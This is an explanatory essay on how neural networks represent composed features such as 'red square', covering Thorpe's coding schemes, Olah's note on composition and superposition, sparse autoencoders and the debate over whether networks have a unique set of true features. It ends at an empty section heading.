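# Composed features and the question of a unique set of true features in neural networks

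## Coloured shapes and the codes that can represent them

Composed features are properties that combine to describe an object, as "red" and "square" describe a red square. They come up when researchers who study the inside of artificial neural networks try to list what a network represents. For a network that handles coloured shapes, the list could have separate entries for "red" and "square" or a single entry for "red square", and both lists may account for everything the researchers can measure. Much of the field's work is making such lists and reasoning from them, so it matters whether one list is the true one and what "true" would mean.

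In this literature, a *feature* is a property of the input that a network represents. "Red" and "square" are *component features*, and a representation that uses several of them at once is a *factored code*. "Red square", treated as a single feature, is a *combination feature*, and a representation with one such feature for each combination is a *combined code*.

Natural data contains many combinations of the same properties because the causes of those properties are partly separate. A factory paints the same car body in a dozen colours, and uses the same paint on vans and buses. In English, almost any noun can be singular or plural, and either form can appear with a past or present tense verb. But some combinations are much more common than others. Most ripe bananas are yellow, and a roadside octagon is nearly always a red stop sign, while purple octagons are possible but rare. Someone who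 had seen only red octagons would have no reason to distinguish the colour from the shape, and the same applies to a network trained on such data.

### Activations, directions and sparse autoencoders

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each *neuron* in a layer computes one number, and these numbers are the layer's *activations* on that input. The activations of a layer with m neurons form a vector, a point in a space of m dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a study of very small networks led by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, starts from the hypothesis that each feature has its own *direction* in this space. If feature i has the direction Wᵢ and is present with strength xᵢ, the activation vector is the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, with one term for each feature present. The usual illustration is word embeddings, the vectors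 that represent words in language models. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". Similarly, in an example from *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025), the vectors for an elephant and a pink ball add up to roughly the vector for an image that contains both.

That sum treats the pink ball as one item, but the vector for the pink ball may itself be a sum of "pink" and "ball". Elhage and colleagues point out that whether a representation counts as linear depends on what one considers the features to be. They also found "feature" hard to define. Of the three working definitions they considered, the one they had in mind while writing equates features with properties that would each get a neuron in a sufficiently large model. This definition doesn't settle which features a red square has, since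 a large enough network might have a neuron for red, a neuron for red squares, or both.

A space of m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to one another, but *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* explains that the number of directions that can be *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with m. A network can therefore store more features than a layer has dimensions, which is called *superposition*. This causes interference: when one feature is active, the features whose directions overlap with it look slightly active too. Interference seldom does harm if the features are *sparse*, meaning that most are absent on most inputs. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this by training a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and reconstruct them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones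 at right angles and dropped the other three. With sparse features, it stored more than two, in overlapping directions. A purely linear version of the network never did so; superposition appeared only when the output passed through a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and so filters out small amounts of interference.

Under superposition nobody can read the features off the neurons one by one, and researchers need another way to find the directions. A popular tool for the job is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second and much simpler network that a researcher trains on the activations of the first. It has two parts. The encoder takes an activation vector a and computes a long list of numbers z, the activations of its *latents*, of which there are usually many more than a has dimensions:

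z = ReLU(E a + b)

The decoder tries to rebuild the activation vector from the latents:

â = D z + c

E and D are matrices, b and c are constant vectors, and training adjusts all four. Each column of D is a direction, and the columns together form the SAE's dictionary. In the classic version, training minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ (|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

where the squared distance measures how badly the SAE rebuilds the activations and the bracket, the *L1* of the latents, adds up how active they are. The number λ sets how much reconstruction error the SAE will accept in return for less activity. A related quantity, *L0*, counts the latents that are active at all on an input. Some SAEs do without the L1 term and limit L0 directly: those of the BatchTopK type, which *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) examines, keep only the largest latent activations across a batch of inputs and set the rest to zero.

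This loss does not refer to colours, shapes or the features of the network under study. Suppose a layer represents a red square as r + s, the sum of a direction for red and a direction for square. A dictionary that contains r and s reconstructs this vector perfectly with two active latents, and a dictionary with a single latent along r + s does so with one. For three colours and three shapes, six component latents and nine combination latents both reconstruct every vector perfectly, so their losses differ only in the sparsity term. A combined dictionary can always describe a factored code in this way, but a factored dictionary fits only activations that already have the additive structure. If a layer gives each coloured shape its own direction, orthogonal to all the others, no set of colour and shape directions will add up to the right vectors.

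So a latent is a candidate for a feature and needs checking. This is easiest on synthetic data, where researchers choose the features themselves. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran this check in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, and their SAEs recovered only 9 per cent of the features they had chosen.

### Thorpe's sixteen objects

The example of coloured shapes comes from a decades-long debate among neuroscientists and early neural-network researchers over how a population of neurons divides up the work of representing things. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) describes the simplest scheme, which uses one computing element for each entity, and calls it a local representation. Any scheme in which neurons share the work was called "distributed", so the term covered many different schemes. Thorpe (1989) used coloured shapes to illustrate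 some of the possibilities between the local and distributed extremes. Chris Olah, one of the researchers behind *Toy Models of Superposition*, took up the example again in May 2023. His informal note, *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023), has almost the same title as the 1986 chapter and examines how the older idea relates to superposition.

The set consists of four shapes in four colours, sixteen objects in all. Every neuron is either on or off. Thorpe gives four codes:

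| Code | What the code has features for | Neurons needed | What a red square turns on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 16 colour-shape pairs | 16 | the "red square" neuron |
| Semi-local | 4 colours and 4 shapes | 8 | the "red" neuron and the "square" neuron |
| Semi-distributed | 4 colours and 4 shapes, overlapping | fewer than 8 | a pattern on the colour neurons and a pattern on the shape neurons |
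| Dense | 16 colour-shape pairs, overlapping | 4 | one of the 16 on/off patterns |

Olah compares the codes by asking what a neuron in the next layer could pick out. The neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and fires if the sum exceeds a threshold.

**The local code** is wasteful but extremely flexible. A later neuron can respond to any group of the 16 objects, using a weight of 1 on the neurons for those objects, a weight of 0 on the rest, and a threshold of one half. That makes 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible groups. Olah's example is a neuron that fires for black circles and white triangles but not for black triangles or white circles. The code can also represent two objects at once, since a red circle and a blue square each turn on their own neuron. However, the number of neurons grows quickly as properties are added. A third property with four values, such as size, raises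 it to 64, and a fourth raises it to 256. What the next layer learns about red squares also doesn't carry over to other objects, such as red circles, because no two objects share a neuron.

**The semi-local code** is the factored one. Adding a third property here raises the number of neurons from eight to twelve, and what the network learns about red applies to every red shape, including shapes it has never seen in red. A later neuron can read any colour or any shape from a single input. It can also pick out one object, by adding "red" and "square" and setting its threshold between 1 and 2. But it cannot select Olah's black circles and white triangles. Call the weights on the four relevant inputs b (black), w (white), c (circle) and t (triangle), and the threshold θ. To fire only for the wanted objects, the neuron needs b + c and w + t to exceed θ, while b + t and w + c must not. Each pair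 of sums adds up to b + w + c + t, so this total would have to be both greater than 2θ and not greater than 2θ, which is impossible.

This code has a worse problem with two objects at once. A red circle next to a blue square turns on "red", "blue", "circle" and "square", and so does a red square next to a blue circle. This is the *binding problem*. Bau (2024), in *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, finds the same problem in the work of Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, who use points on a plane. If one group of neurons holds the x coordinate and another holds the y coordinate, the scheme works for one point, but with two points it no longer shows which x belongs to which y. Elhage and colleagues mention the problem in a footnote and set it aside, treating a red triangle with a blue square as four features that are present together. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024)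 offers a guide to the separate research question of how trained networks handle several objects, or whether they bind features at all.

**The semi-distributed code** keeps the colours and the shapes as its features, but colours share neurons with other colours, and shapes with other shapes. Olah writes it as a pair of sums, in which neurons A and B together mean green and neurons D and E together mean square. Neuron A means little by itself because it also takes part in other colours. For Olah, the natural unit of this code is therefore a combination of neurons, or a direction, rather than a single neuron. A later neuron can still detect green by adding A and B, provided its threshold is too high for colours that turn on only one of the two to activate it. The proof about black circles and white triangles still applies, because any weighted sum still splits into a part that depends on the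 colour and a part that depends on the shape. With two objects in view, the code still loses which colour belongs to which shape, and the colours themselves can become ambiguous, since two overlapping colour patterns may together contain a third.

**The dense code** uses as few neurons as possible, just as four bits suffice to write sixteen numbers. Olah calls it maximal superposition. He also points out that its features are once again the colour-shape pairs of the local code. Each object gets its own pattern, regardless of what it has in common with others. A later neuron can still single out one object, with a positive weight on every neuron that should be on and a negative weight on every neuron that should be off, but it usually can't single out a colour. For example, the red square might have the pattern 0011 and the red circle 1100, while the blue square has 0101 and the blue circle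 1010. Each pair of patterns adds up to 1111, so whatever the weights, the weighted sums for the two reds have the same total as those for the two blues, and no threshold can have both reds above it and both blues below. If a red square and a blue square appear together, the neurons that are on form the pattern 0111, which belongs to some other, single object.

*Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014), a psychology paper by Bowers and colleagues, calls blends of this kind the "superposition catastrophe". ("Superposition" there means overlaying the patterns of several items, not storing more features than there are dimensions.) Bowers and colleagues argue that selective neurons, which respond to few things, allow short-term memory to hold several words, objects or faces at once. If that is right, a system that often deals with several objects has a reason to form some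 combination features even where components would require fewer features. A dense code suits a system that represents only one thing at a time. Elhage and colleagues suggest the example of a reaching movement towards one of several targets, far enough apart that the arm can go to only one.

Codes with the same number of neurons can have different features. If two neurons encoded colour and two encoded shape, the four neurons would produce the same sixteen patterns as the dense code, one per object, and a later neuron could read every colour and every shape. The features would differ from those of the dense code only because the patterns would be assigned to objects differently.

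### A probe for "red"

Researchers often test for a feature with a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of activations that they fit to predict a label. If the probe predicts "red" well on new inputs, they conclude that the layer represents red. Olah applies this method to the local code, where a probe with a weight of 1 on each of the four neurons for red objects and 0 on the rest predicts "red" perfectly. Yet he says it does not seem right to understand this code as having a "red" feature. The code has sixteen features, four of which are for red objects.

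In the local code, a probe can succeed for any group of objects, so success with "red" is no better evidence for a red feature than success with "black circle or white triangle" would be for a feature representing that pairing. In the semi-local code, the probe for red also succeeds, but the probe for black circles and white triangles must fail. A researcher who tests only for properties that people find natural will therefore see perfect scores in both codes and cannot tell which one the network uses.

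One can dispute Olah's verdict on this toy case. Suppose that the next layer always adds up the four red neurons and acts on the total. The network then uses red, even though no single neuron in the first layer represents it, so one might count red as a feature after all. Whether it counts depends on whether features are parts of a layer's code or parts of what the network does with that code. Olah's note does not discuss this question.

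### Composition and superposition as rivals

Thorpe's codes range from one active neuron among sixteen to as many as four among four. Olah classifies them by two separate strategies instead of placing them on a single scale. *Composition* describes objects by combining independent features, and *superposition* packs more features into a layer than it has neurons. The local code uses neither strategy, the semi-local code uses only composition, the dense code uses only superposition, and the semi-distributed code uses both.

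He dismisses another sense of "distributed" as trivial. Rotating the axes of the activation space can make every neuron take part in representing every object, but the features are still at right angles to each other, though no longer lined up with neurons, so the code contains no superposition. Elhage and colleagues make the same observation about codes with orthogonal feature directions, which are all equivalent for a later layer that reads them linearly.

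Olah then argues that composition and superposition compete for a layer's volume, his term for the number of distinct states it can take. A layer with m bits has on the order of exp(m) states, or exactly 2^m if its neurons are either on or off. If n features compose freely, any subset of them can occur and each subset needs its own state. That requires on the order of exp(n) states, so n can be no larger than m. If the items never occur together, each needs only one state, and the layer can represent on the order of exp(m) of them, although retrieving them takes a nonlinearity. For example, ten on-or-off neurons can represent ten freely composing features or 1,024 mutually exclusive items.

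Most real features lie somewhere in between. An object has one main colour, so the eight neurons of the semi-local code use only 16 of their 256 possible patterns. Olah describes the unused patterns as holes in the compositional space, where a network can store other features. This is how the semi-distributed code can save neurons and still compose. For example, if at most two features are active together, ten on/off neurons have 1,024 states, which is enough for the 991 possible combinations of 44 features but not for the 1,036 combinations of 45.

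Counting states gives an upper limit on the number of features but doesn't guarantee that a later neuron can read them out. To study when it can, Olah and Elhage et al. both turn to compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a mostly zero vector from a few measurements. If only k of n values are nonzero, the number of measurements needed to recover them grows at least in proportion to k log(n/k). Here the values are features and the measurements are neurons, so with k fixed, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Elhage et al. note that in their toy networks each feature is active with a fixed probability, so k grows with n. The number of features can then grow only in proportion to the number of neurons, by a factor that increases as the features become rarer.

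Olah attributes generalisation from one object to others to composition, and the storage of more features than there are neurons to superposition. More composition tends to mean less superposition, and vice versa, which undercuts the common claim that distributed representations provide both benefits at once. The distinction matters to him in practice because a person could hope to study a network through its component features rather than through every combination of them. Ten properties with four values each give 40 component features but 4¹⁰ combinations, a little over a million.

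### From the note to the dispute over true features

Olah makes a modest claim. He separates two ideas that shared one name, argues that they are in tension, and shows that the same sixteen objects can be described by different sets of features. He disclaims novelty, suspects that neuroscientists or connectionists may have drawn the distinction before him, and asks readers to treat the note as a colleague's informal ideas. His neurons are binary and he trains no network. Most importantly, he always knows which features a code has, because he or Thorpe designed it.

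Nobody has that knowledge about a trained network. Researchers have its activations, and perhaps its weights, and must infer the features from them. In this setting, writers on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) questioned whether there is a unique set of true features. In February 2024, Demian Till argued in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* that the L1 term may lead an SAE to learn common combinations of features instead of the individual features that researchers want. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* tested this concern with a modified version of Anthropic's toy network in which the data consisted of composed features.

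There are three views on this question. The first is that a single set of true features exists and that good enough tools will find it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues call such a set *canonical*, meaning that it is unique and complete and that its features cannot be divided further, and they argue that SAEs do not find it. The second view is that the true features are the ones the network itself computes with. They would then be a property of the model's weights, as *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* proposes, and not of the dictionary a researcher trains. The third is that no set is privileged. On this view, "red" plus "square" and "red square" are two descriptions of the same activity, and a researcher may choose whichever suits the purpose.

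## The view that one set of true features exists and can be found

Anyone who believes in a single set of true features needs a definition of "feature" that doesn't depend on a particular network or dictionary, because otherwise each network and dictionary would have its own set. Elhage and colleagues saw problems with two of their three working definitions. The broadest counts any function of the input as a feature. They found this too broad because it makes "cat + car", which seemed to them a mixture of features, as much a feature as "cat" or "car". A stricter definition admits only properties that people can understand, but it would exclude, say, a chemical structure that the protein-folding network AlphaFold had discovered and that no chemist yet recognised. That left a third, which counts a property as a feature if a sufficiently large network "will reliably dedicate a neuron to representing"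 it.

Their example is the curve detector, a neuron that responds to curved edges. Curve detectors appear in one vision model after another above a certain size, so "curve" is a feature. The definition requires only that each feature gets its own neuron in some large enough network, which Elhage and colleagues expect to happen as long as some features matter more than others. No network has to be free of superposition, and they explain in a footnote that even arbitrarily large networks may keep many of their features in overlapping directions. They admit that the definition is slightly circular. It also doesn't help with a feature that researchers have seen only in superposition, which is the usual case.

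The view is well supported for toy networks. Elhage and colleagues call the sparse features in theirs the "ground truth" of the model, which they can do because they supplied each feature as a separate input. Nobody can do this with a language model, so people who hold the view need other reasons to expect different networks to learn the same set of features.

### A dictionary of unlimited size

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the idea to a language model in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). They trained SAEs on the single layer of 512 neurons in a very small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The SAEs ranged in size from 512 to 131,072 latents. In the larger SAEs, groups of narrower latents replaced single latents, which the researchers called feature splitting.

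One of their examples is base64, a way of writing binary data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The SAE with 512 latents had one latent for base64, which seemed to fire on every token (a word or fragment that the network reads as a unit) of such strings. The SE with 4,096 latents had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more. One of the three responded more to letters and another more to digits. Both promoted largely the same next tokens, but the digit latent promoted digits much less. The researchers attributed this to the way text is split into tokens. Two digits in a row would have formed a single token, so a lone digit is a sign that something else comes next. The third latent had no obvious pattern until they noticed that it responded strongly to a token that decodes to six spaces. They then found that it fired on base64 strings that encode readable text.

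To explain such cases, Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is "some idealized set of features that dictionary learning would return" if the dictionary's size were unlimited. These "true features", which they keep in quotation marks, often come in clusters. The members of a cluster have similar effects on the network's output, so their directions lie close together, and a dictionary with too few latents covers the whole cluster with one. On this reading, the single base64 latent summarised several finer features. Researchers then wouldn't need to know the right number of features in advance, because they could get an overview from a small dictionary and the details from a larger one.

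Bricken and colleagues hedged the conjecture. They said they were agnostic on whether networks are really composed of features or whether features are just a convenient description. They also allowed that some features may form a continuous "feature manifold" instead of lying along single directions. If a network represented hue as a circle, for example, a dictionary could divide the circle into ten colours or ten thousand, and splitting could continue indefinitely. They conceded that such a manifold may have no correct number of features to find. The splitting they observed was also less orderly than the base64 example suggests, since latents merged as well as split from one dictionary to the next.

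### Economy and generalisation

The usual reason to expect component features is that a network needs fewer of them than combination features, as Thorpe's semi-local code showed. Five colours and three shapes need 5 + 3 = 8 component features instead of 5 × 3 = 15 combination features. Ten properties with ten values each need 100 component features instead of ten billion (10¹⁰) combination features. Even if a network had room for ten billion directions, it could hardly learn to use them, because a training set of a billion objects would leave at least nine-tenths of the combinations without an example.

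With this saving, each object needs ten active features instead of one. The saving also depends on how many of the combinations occur in the data. If only sixty of the ten billion ever occurred, the combined code would have the shorter list of features.

The economy argument is also hard to reconcile with the 2023 reading of feature splitting. A latent for digits in base64 could be replaced by two components, "base64" and "digit", and the economy argument favours the components. Under the 2023 conjecture, the narrower latent is closer to the truth. If the same were true of coloured shapes, "red" in a small dictionary would be a summary of "red square", "red circle" and so on. So someone can believe in one true set of features without knowing whether it contains components or their combinations.

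Generalisation is a second reason to expect components. Elhage and colleagues suggest that giving features their own directions lets a network apply what it has learned to inputs unlike those it has seen, an idea they credit especially to the machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio. Thorpe's codes generalise differently because training adjusts a connection only when the feature at its start is active. If a robot has learned to avoid red circles and red triangles, a connection from "red" to "avoid" also works for the first red square it meets, while a connection from "red square" is still untrained. The connection from "red" also helps during training, since each red object improves the response to all the others.

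But separate components can't capture effects specific to a combination, and Bricken and colleagues found what may be an example. One of their larger dictionaries had over a hundred latents that responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts, such as "the" in physics and "the" in mathematics. A factored code would have one feature for "the" and one for physics. The network would score each possible next word by adding a score for how well it follows "the" to a score for how common it is in physics. A dedicated feature for "the" in physics allows sharper predictions, because it can raise a word's score by more than that sum. Thorpe's semi-local code had the same limit, since no later neuron could respond only to black circles and white triangles.

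Bricken and colleagues considered whether their L1 penalty had turned a factored code into these latents, but thought it likely that the network itself used combination features to some extent. If so, the true set would include both single-property features and combinations. The need to generalise gives a network a reason to have a "red" feature, but no reason to lack a "red square" feature when that combination requires its own response.

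### The same features in different models

If the true features come from the data and the task, separately trained networks should learn similar ones. Bricken and colleagues tested this by training a second transformer, identical to the first except for its random starting weights, and fitting an SAE with 4,096 latents to each. For each latent from the first transformer, they found the latent from the second whose activations correlated best with its own over about 41 million tokens. The median of these best correlations was 0.72, where 1 would be a perfect match, and a latent for Arabic script had a match with a correlation of 0.91. For individual neurons, compared in the same way, the median was 0.46. This comparison somewhat favors the latents, since each had 4,096 possible matches and each neuron had 512.

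To check whether these latents mainly reflect the text rather than the networks, the researchers shuffled the transformer's weights and trained an SAE on the result. Many of its latents fired on a single token, and the researchers could make little sense of the others, so the richer latents depended on what the network had learned. Still, the two trained transformers had the same architecture and training data, and Bricken and colleagues called this the most minimal kind of universality one could hope for.

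Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, set a harder test by training one SAE on four language models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3 families. The models differ in architecture and divide text into tokens differently, so the researchers first aligned the passages. The SAE has a separate encoder and decoder for each model but a single list of latents, so each latent has its own direction in each model and has to represent the same thing in all of them. On average, the shared SAE explained 80.3 per cent of the variance in the activations, compared with 83.1 per cent for SAEs each trained on a single model. When each model's encoder independently selected 128 latents for a piece of text, the four selections had an average of 59 latents in common. The activations of a shared latent also correlated across models 1.8 times as strongly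 as those of latents from separate SAEs that the researchers paired after training.

Some of this agreement comes from the training, which rewards the shared SAE for reconstructing one model's activations from another's latents. Pairing up separately trained SAEs avoids that problem, but Ognev and colleagues note that it matches only a minority of latents. The models also use the shared latents somewhat differently. Scores for each latent's role in reading the input and in shaping the output correlated between models at only about 0.5. The researchers claim only that a shared dictionary can be learned for these four models. They also warn against treating it as an inventory with one latent per concept, since the word "United", for example, had two.

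Kim, Mun and Han obtained a similar result in *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026). They translated the activations of four models into a common space and trained a single SAE there, without labels showing which model each activation came from. On the same input, any two models shared about 24 of their 32 active latents. The overlap was just as large for a fifth model that was not used to train the SAE, although the translation step had already aligned all the activations.

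Recurrence is good evidence that networks trained on similar text develop similar structure. It is weaker evidence for one particular list of features, because a structure that several models share can still have several descriptions. If all four models shared a factored code for coloured shapes, a combined dictionary would still fit it. Even on a single model, SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights learn partly different latents.

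### Why safety researchers wanted a complete list

Elhage and colleagues looked for true features so that they could justifiably be confident that a network would never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive people. Tests cannot cover every input, but a complete list of features would allow claims about all inputs, and so might reveal dangers that nobody had thought to test for.

Because of superposition, researchers can't list the true features simply by going through the neurons. Elhage and colleagues argue that finding the feature directions is much the same problem as removing the superposition, because once the directions are known, compressed sensing can usually expand the activations into those of a larger network with one neuron per feature.

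They hoped to use such a list to show that no feature for deception takes part in certain of the network's computations. They didn't expect to show that the network has no such features, because a network that models the world has to represent bad behaviour, as a novelist does.

This plan needs a list of features that is complete, short enough to inspect and made up of the units the network uses. Suppose that the list has separate entries for deception about money, about health and about hundreds of other subjects, but none for deception in general. An inspector would have to recognise that all these entries are related, and could still miss deception about a subject that the list doesn't cover. If the network also has a general feature for deception, the list omits the feature the inspector is looking for. The list must also be short because nobody could check ten billion combinations one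 by one. Critics such as the researcher Lewis Smith doubt that features of this kind account for everything a network does.

### The atomic theory

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) defend this view in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that a model builds each activation vector from a fixed stock of M *atomic* features, of which at most K are active on any input. Under this assumption, they prove that, with sufficiently varied data, no other equally economical dictionary can describe the activations exactly. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove that the atomic features exist, and that one could even take so strong a conclusion as evidence against the assumption, given how much SAEs vary.

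Peng and colleagues respond to the variation with what they call the recovery principle. An SAE with fewer than M latents, trained at a suitable level of sparsity, should learn the most common atoms approximately as they are, rather than blends of them. They illustrate the reason with a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk from the window every day and has to describe life in very few words. The word "sidewalktree" would be useful at first, but to mention a tree standing alone, the person would have to combine it with a second word, "nosidewalk". The words "tree" and "sidewalk" take up no more of the vocabulary and describe the lone tree with one word. The example requires some trees to stand alone, just as separating "red" from "octagon" requires octagons of other colours, and they accept that no method can separate atoms that always occur together.

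In 2023, Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a small dictionary would give a blurred version of the true features, which a larger one would replace with sharper ones. According to the recovery principle, a small dictionary already contains the most common true features, and a larger one keeps them and adds rarer ones. A broad latent such as "base64" may disappear at some dictionary sizes, replaced by narrower ones, but it should return in a still larger dictionary and remain alongside them.

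Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn texts into vectors, using SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents. In SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents, about 70 per cent of the latents had a match in every larger size. When they trained SAEs on five different collections of text, any two shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their latents. For principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions of greatest variation, the figure was at most 15 per cent and usually zero. In three hierarchies, of word prefixes, places and species, recovery at every level was best in one of the two largest sizes. In some cases, a broad latent faded as the SAE size increased and then came back, as predicted.

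These results count against the idea that larger dictionaries only produce finer latents. The returning latents are the strongest evidence, because the older account of splitting gave no reason to expect them. The 70 per cent figure is weaker evidence, since SAEs trained on the same data with the same objective might learn the same latents whether or not atoms exist. Changing the data is a better test, but the theory allows different texts to have different common atoms, so it is unclear how low the overlap would have to be to refute it. The principle also requires a level of sparsity suited to K, which nobody knows for a real model, although simulations by Peng and colleagues suggest the match need not be exact.

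The theory allows both a broad feature and a narrower one that is active only alongside it to be atoms. For coloured shapes, a network could therefore have "red", "square" and "red square" together, rather than only the features on one of the two lists, and a large enough SAE should find all three.

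## The view that the true features are those the network computes with

Peng and colleagues define atomic features by how a model builds its activations. The second view instead defines a feature as a variable that later layers use. Olah's note left open whether a local code can have a red feature. On this view, it has one if and only if later layers use red, however well a probe predicts the colour.

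### Features of the activations and features of the model

Activations are transformations of the inputs, so they carry patterns from the data, including patterns that make no difference to what the network computes. Suppose a network adds two numbers, x and y, and every training example lies on a spiral in the plane. The activations in the layer that holds x and y will then lie on the spiral too. An SAE with enough latents would divide the spiral into short stretches with one latent each, and a researcher might well name them. But the network adds x and y in the same way for every point in the plane, whether or not it lies on the spiral.

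People who hold this view therefore distinguish *features of the activations* from *features of the model*. The features of the activations give the shortest description of the patterns in a layer. The features of the model give the simplest graph of the whole computation, with a node for each feature and a connection wherever one feature affects another. The two sets can differ even when both are sparse. For example, if a layer's activations lie along a curve, an SAE might cover it with 500 latents, while later layers might use only 100 directions, spaced more closely where the task needs precision.

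A network's computation also produces structure in the activations that the network doesn't use. For example, ten ReLU neurons can together approximate x², with output weights that combine their activations into one number. Only one direction in their ten-dimensional activation space affects that number. The activations also vary along other directions, and the activations alone are not enough to identify the one that matters.

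In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual scores for SAEs depend on anything a network has learned. They trained SAEs on language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. Another language model wrote an explanation of each latent and then used it to judge which tokens activate the latent. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the explanations scored about as well for the random versions as for the trained ones. Scores fell close to chance only in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

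The latents themselves differed. In the random versions they tended to respond to one or a few tokens, while in the trained models they became less tied to single tokens in later layers. So the SAEs picked up some learned structure, but a latent that people can explain may not reflect anything the network learned in training. Heap and colleagues add that one could still say a random network performs a simple computation, since it may preserve or amplify sparse structure in its input.

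### Two readouts of the same layer

Coloured shapes are a cleaner test case. Suppose a layer represents red and blue squares and circles with four directions r, b, s and c, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. A red square is then r + s, and a blue circle is b + c. Suppose we attach two different networks to this layer.

The first, a labeller, outputs the colour and the shape. Each of its four neurons reads one direction. The "red" neuron computes r · a, the component of the activation vector a along r, which is 1 for red objects and 0 for blue ones.

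The second, a pricer, gives each object a price. A red square costs 3, a red circle 8, a blue square 7 and a blue circle 1. Separate prices for colours and shapes could not produce this list, because a red square and a blue circle would then have to cost as much together as a red circle and a blue square, and the totals are 4 and 15. The pricer has one neuron for each pair. Its "red square" neuron computes

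ReLU(r · a + s · a − 1)

which is 1 for a red square and 0 for the other three objects, and the neuron's output weight is the price, 3.

The activations are identical in both cases. An SAE trained on them has the same data and the same loss whichever network is attached, so it learns the same dictionary, apart from random variation. That dictionary cannot match both networks. With four latents and a strict limit on L0, the SAE learns the pairs, since each object then needs one active latent instead of two, and the dictionary is wrong for the labeller. For some other data sets the factored code is sparser, but the argument holds either way. Training a single-layer SAE doesn't reveal which code the network uses, because the network need not use the sparser one.

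The weights do distinguish the two networks, as we can see by counting the connections from latents to the next neurons, excluding those that never make a difference. For the labeller, a factored dictionary needs four, one from each latent to the neuron of the same name. A combined dictionary needs eight, because each of its latents affects a colour neuron and a shape neuron. For the pricer, the combined dictionary needs four and the factored one needs eight. If a model's features are those that give the simplest graph, the labeller's features are components and the pricer's are combinations.

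The prices alone would not have shown which features the network computes with. Another network could give the same four prices using the features "red", "square" and "red square". It would start from 1, add 7 for red, add 6 for square and subtract 11 for a red square.

A real layer may also supply many *circuits*, parts of a network that each do one job, and they need not all use the same code. Imagine that a layer represents a thousand animals in a space of fifty attributes such as size and furriness. Some circuits look up facts about elephants, and others use furriness to predict allergies. The activation vector for an elephant is the elephant direction, and it is also a sum of attribute directions. Adding the elephant direction to that sum gives a vector twice as long as the real one. Halving every term corrects the length, but a circuit that reads "elephant" would then appear to get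 half its input from the elephant latent and half from the fifty attributes. If networks work like this, their features do not form a dictionary, and no SAE could have all of them as latents with the right activations.

In an online discussion of this example, Newgas objected that a network which represents an elephant purely as a sum of attributes has no fundamental notion of an elephant, only circuits that each check for grey, big, mammal and so on. If fine-tuning then taught the network which animals score well in Scrabble, the new circuits would check for a slightly different sum, and a tool that labelled both sums "elephant" would hide the difference. The reply was that a good tool should show both sums, but that fine-tuning can also shift an ordinary feature direction. A graph drawn only in attributes would also give every elephant circuit a tangle of connections that explained little,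 just as one can describe any network neuron by neuron and understand very little of it.

### Three objections

Some critics point out that the factored structure can be found in the activations alone, without looking at later layers. In the example, the difference between a red square and a red circle is the same vector as the difference between a blue square and a blue circle. Those differences would not match if each object had its own direction at right angles to the rest, so activations can rule out some codes. But the pricer reads the same layer, and its neurons respond to pairs. Later layers may therefore use something other than the factored structure, even when it is available to them.

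Others would rely on steering, in which a researcher changes the activations along a candidate direction and checks whether the output changes as expected. This should reveal directions that the network ignores, such as the unused ones in the x² example. It is weaker evidence that a direction with an effect is a real feature, since a direction merely close to a real feature also has an effect. For instance, replacing r with b in a red square makes the labeller report a blue square and the pricer output 7, the price of a blue square. Both outputs are what one would expect if colour were a feature.

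Removing s and leaving r alone is a better test. The labeller still outputs red, but none of the pricer's four neurons activate, because none has a total above 1. So steering can distinguish the codes if the researcher designs the test with both in mind, as intervention experiments on real networks try to do. But the test uses an activation vector that no object in the data would produce. Researchers also need another way to find candidate features, because steering only tests them.

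The third objection is that the question is moot. A network has no English concepts, and both "red square" and "red" plus "square" are translations for human readers. In the labeller, a "red square" latent and a "red circle" latent each affect the "red" neuron exactly as a "red" latent would, and together they cover every red object. A researcher who adds up the latents' effects learns the same thing from either dictionary. The factored dictionary may be more convenient, but on this account the combined one is just as accurate.

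Defenders of the distinction answer that if an accurate translation were enough, nobody would need SAEs, because neurons would already provide one. A list of neuron activations is perfectly accurate, unlike an SAE's reconstruction, and every feature direction is some combination of neurons. The critic replies that people can't interpret neurons, whereas a good dictionary would show them which concepts a network represents, and that this would be a great achievement even if the dictionary didn't recover the exact structure.

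The critic is largely right if the only question is what information a layer holds. But the two codes also lead to different predictions. Suppose neither network saw a blue circle in training. The labeller would still name its colour and shape, while the pricer would have had no reason to form a "blue circle" neuron. A combined dictionary that fits the other three objects does not show this difference. Convenience also matters when there are many properties. With ten properties of ten values each, a neuron for red would have one connection in a factored dictionary and a billion in a combined one.

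### Methods that take the computation into account

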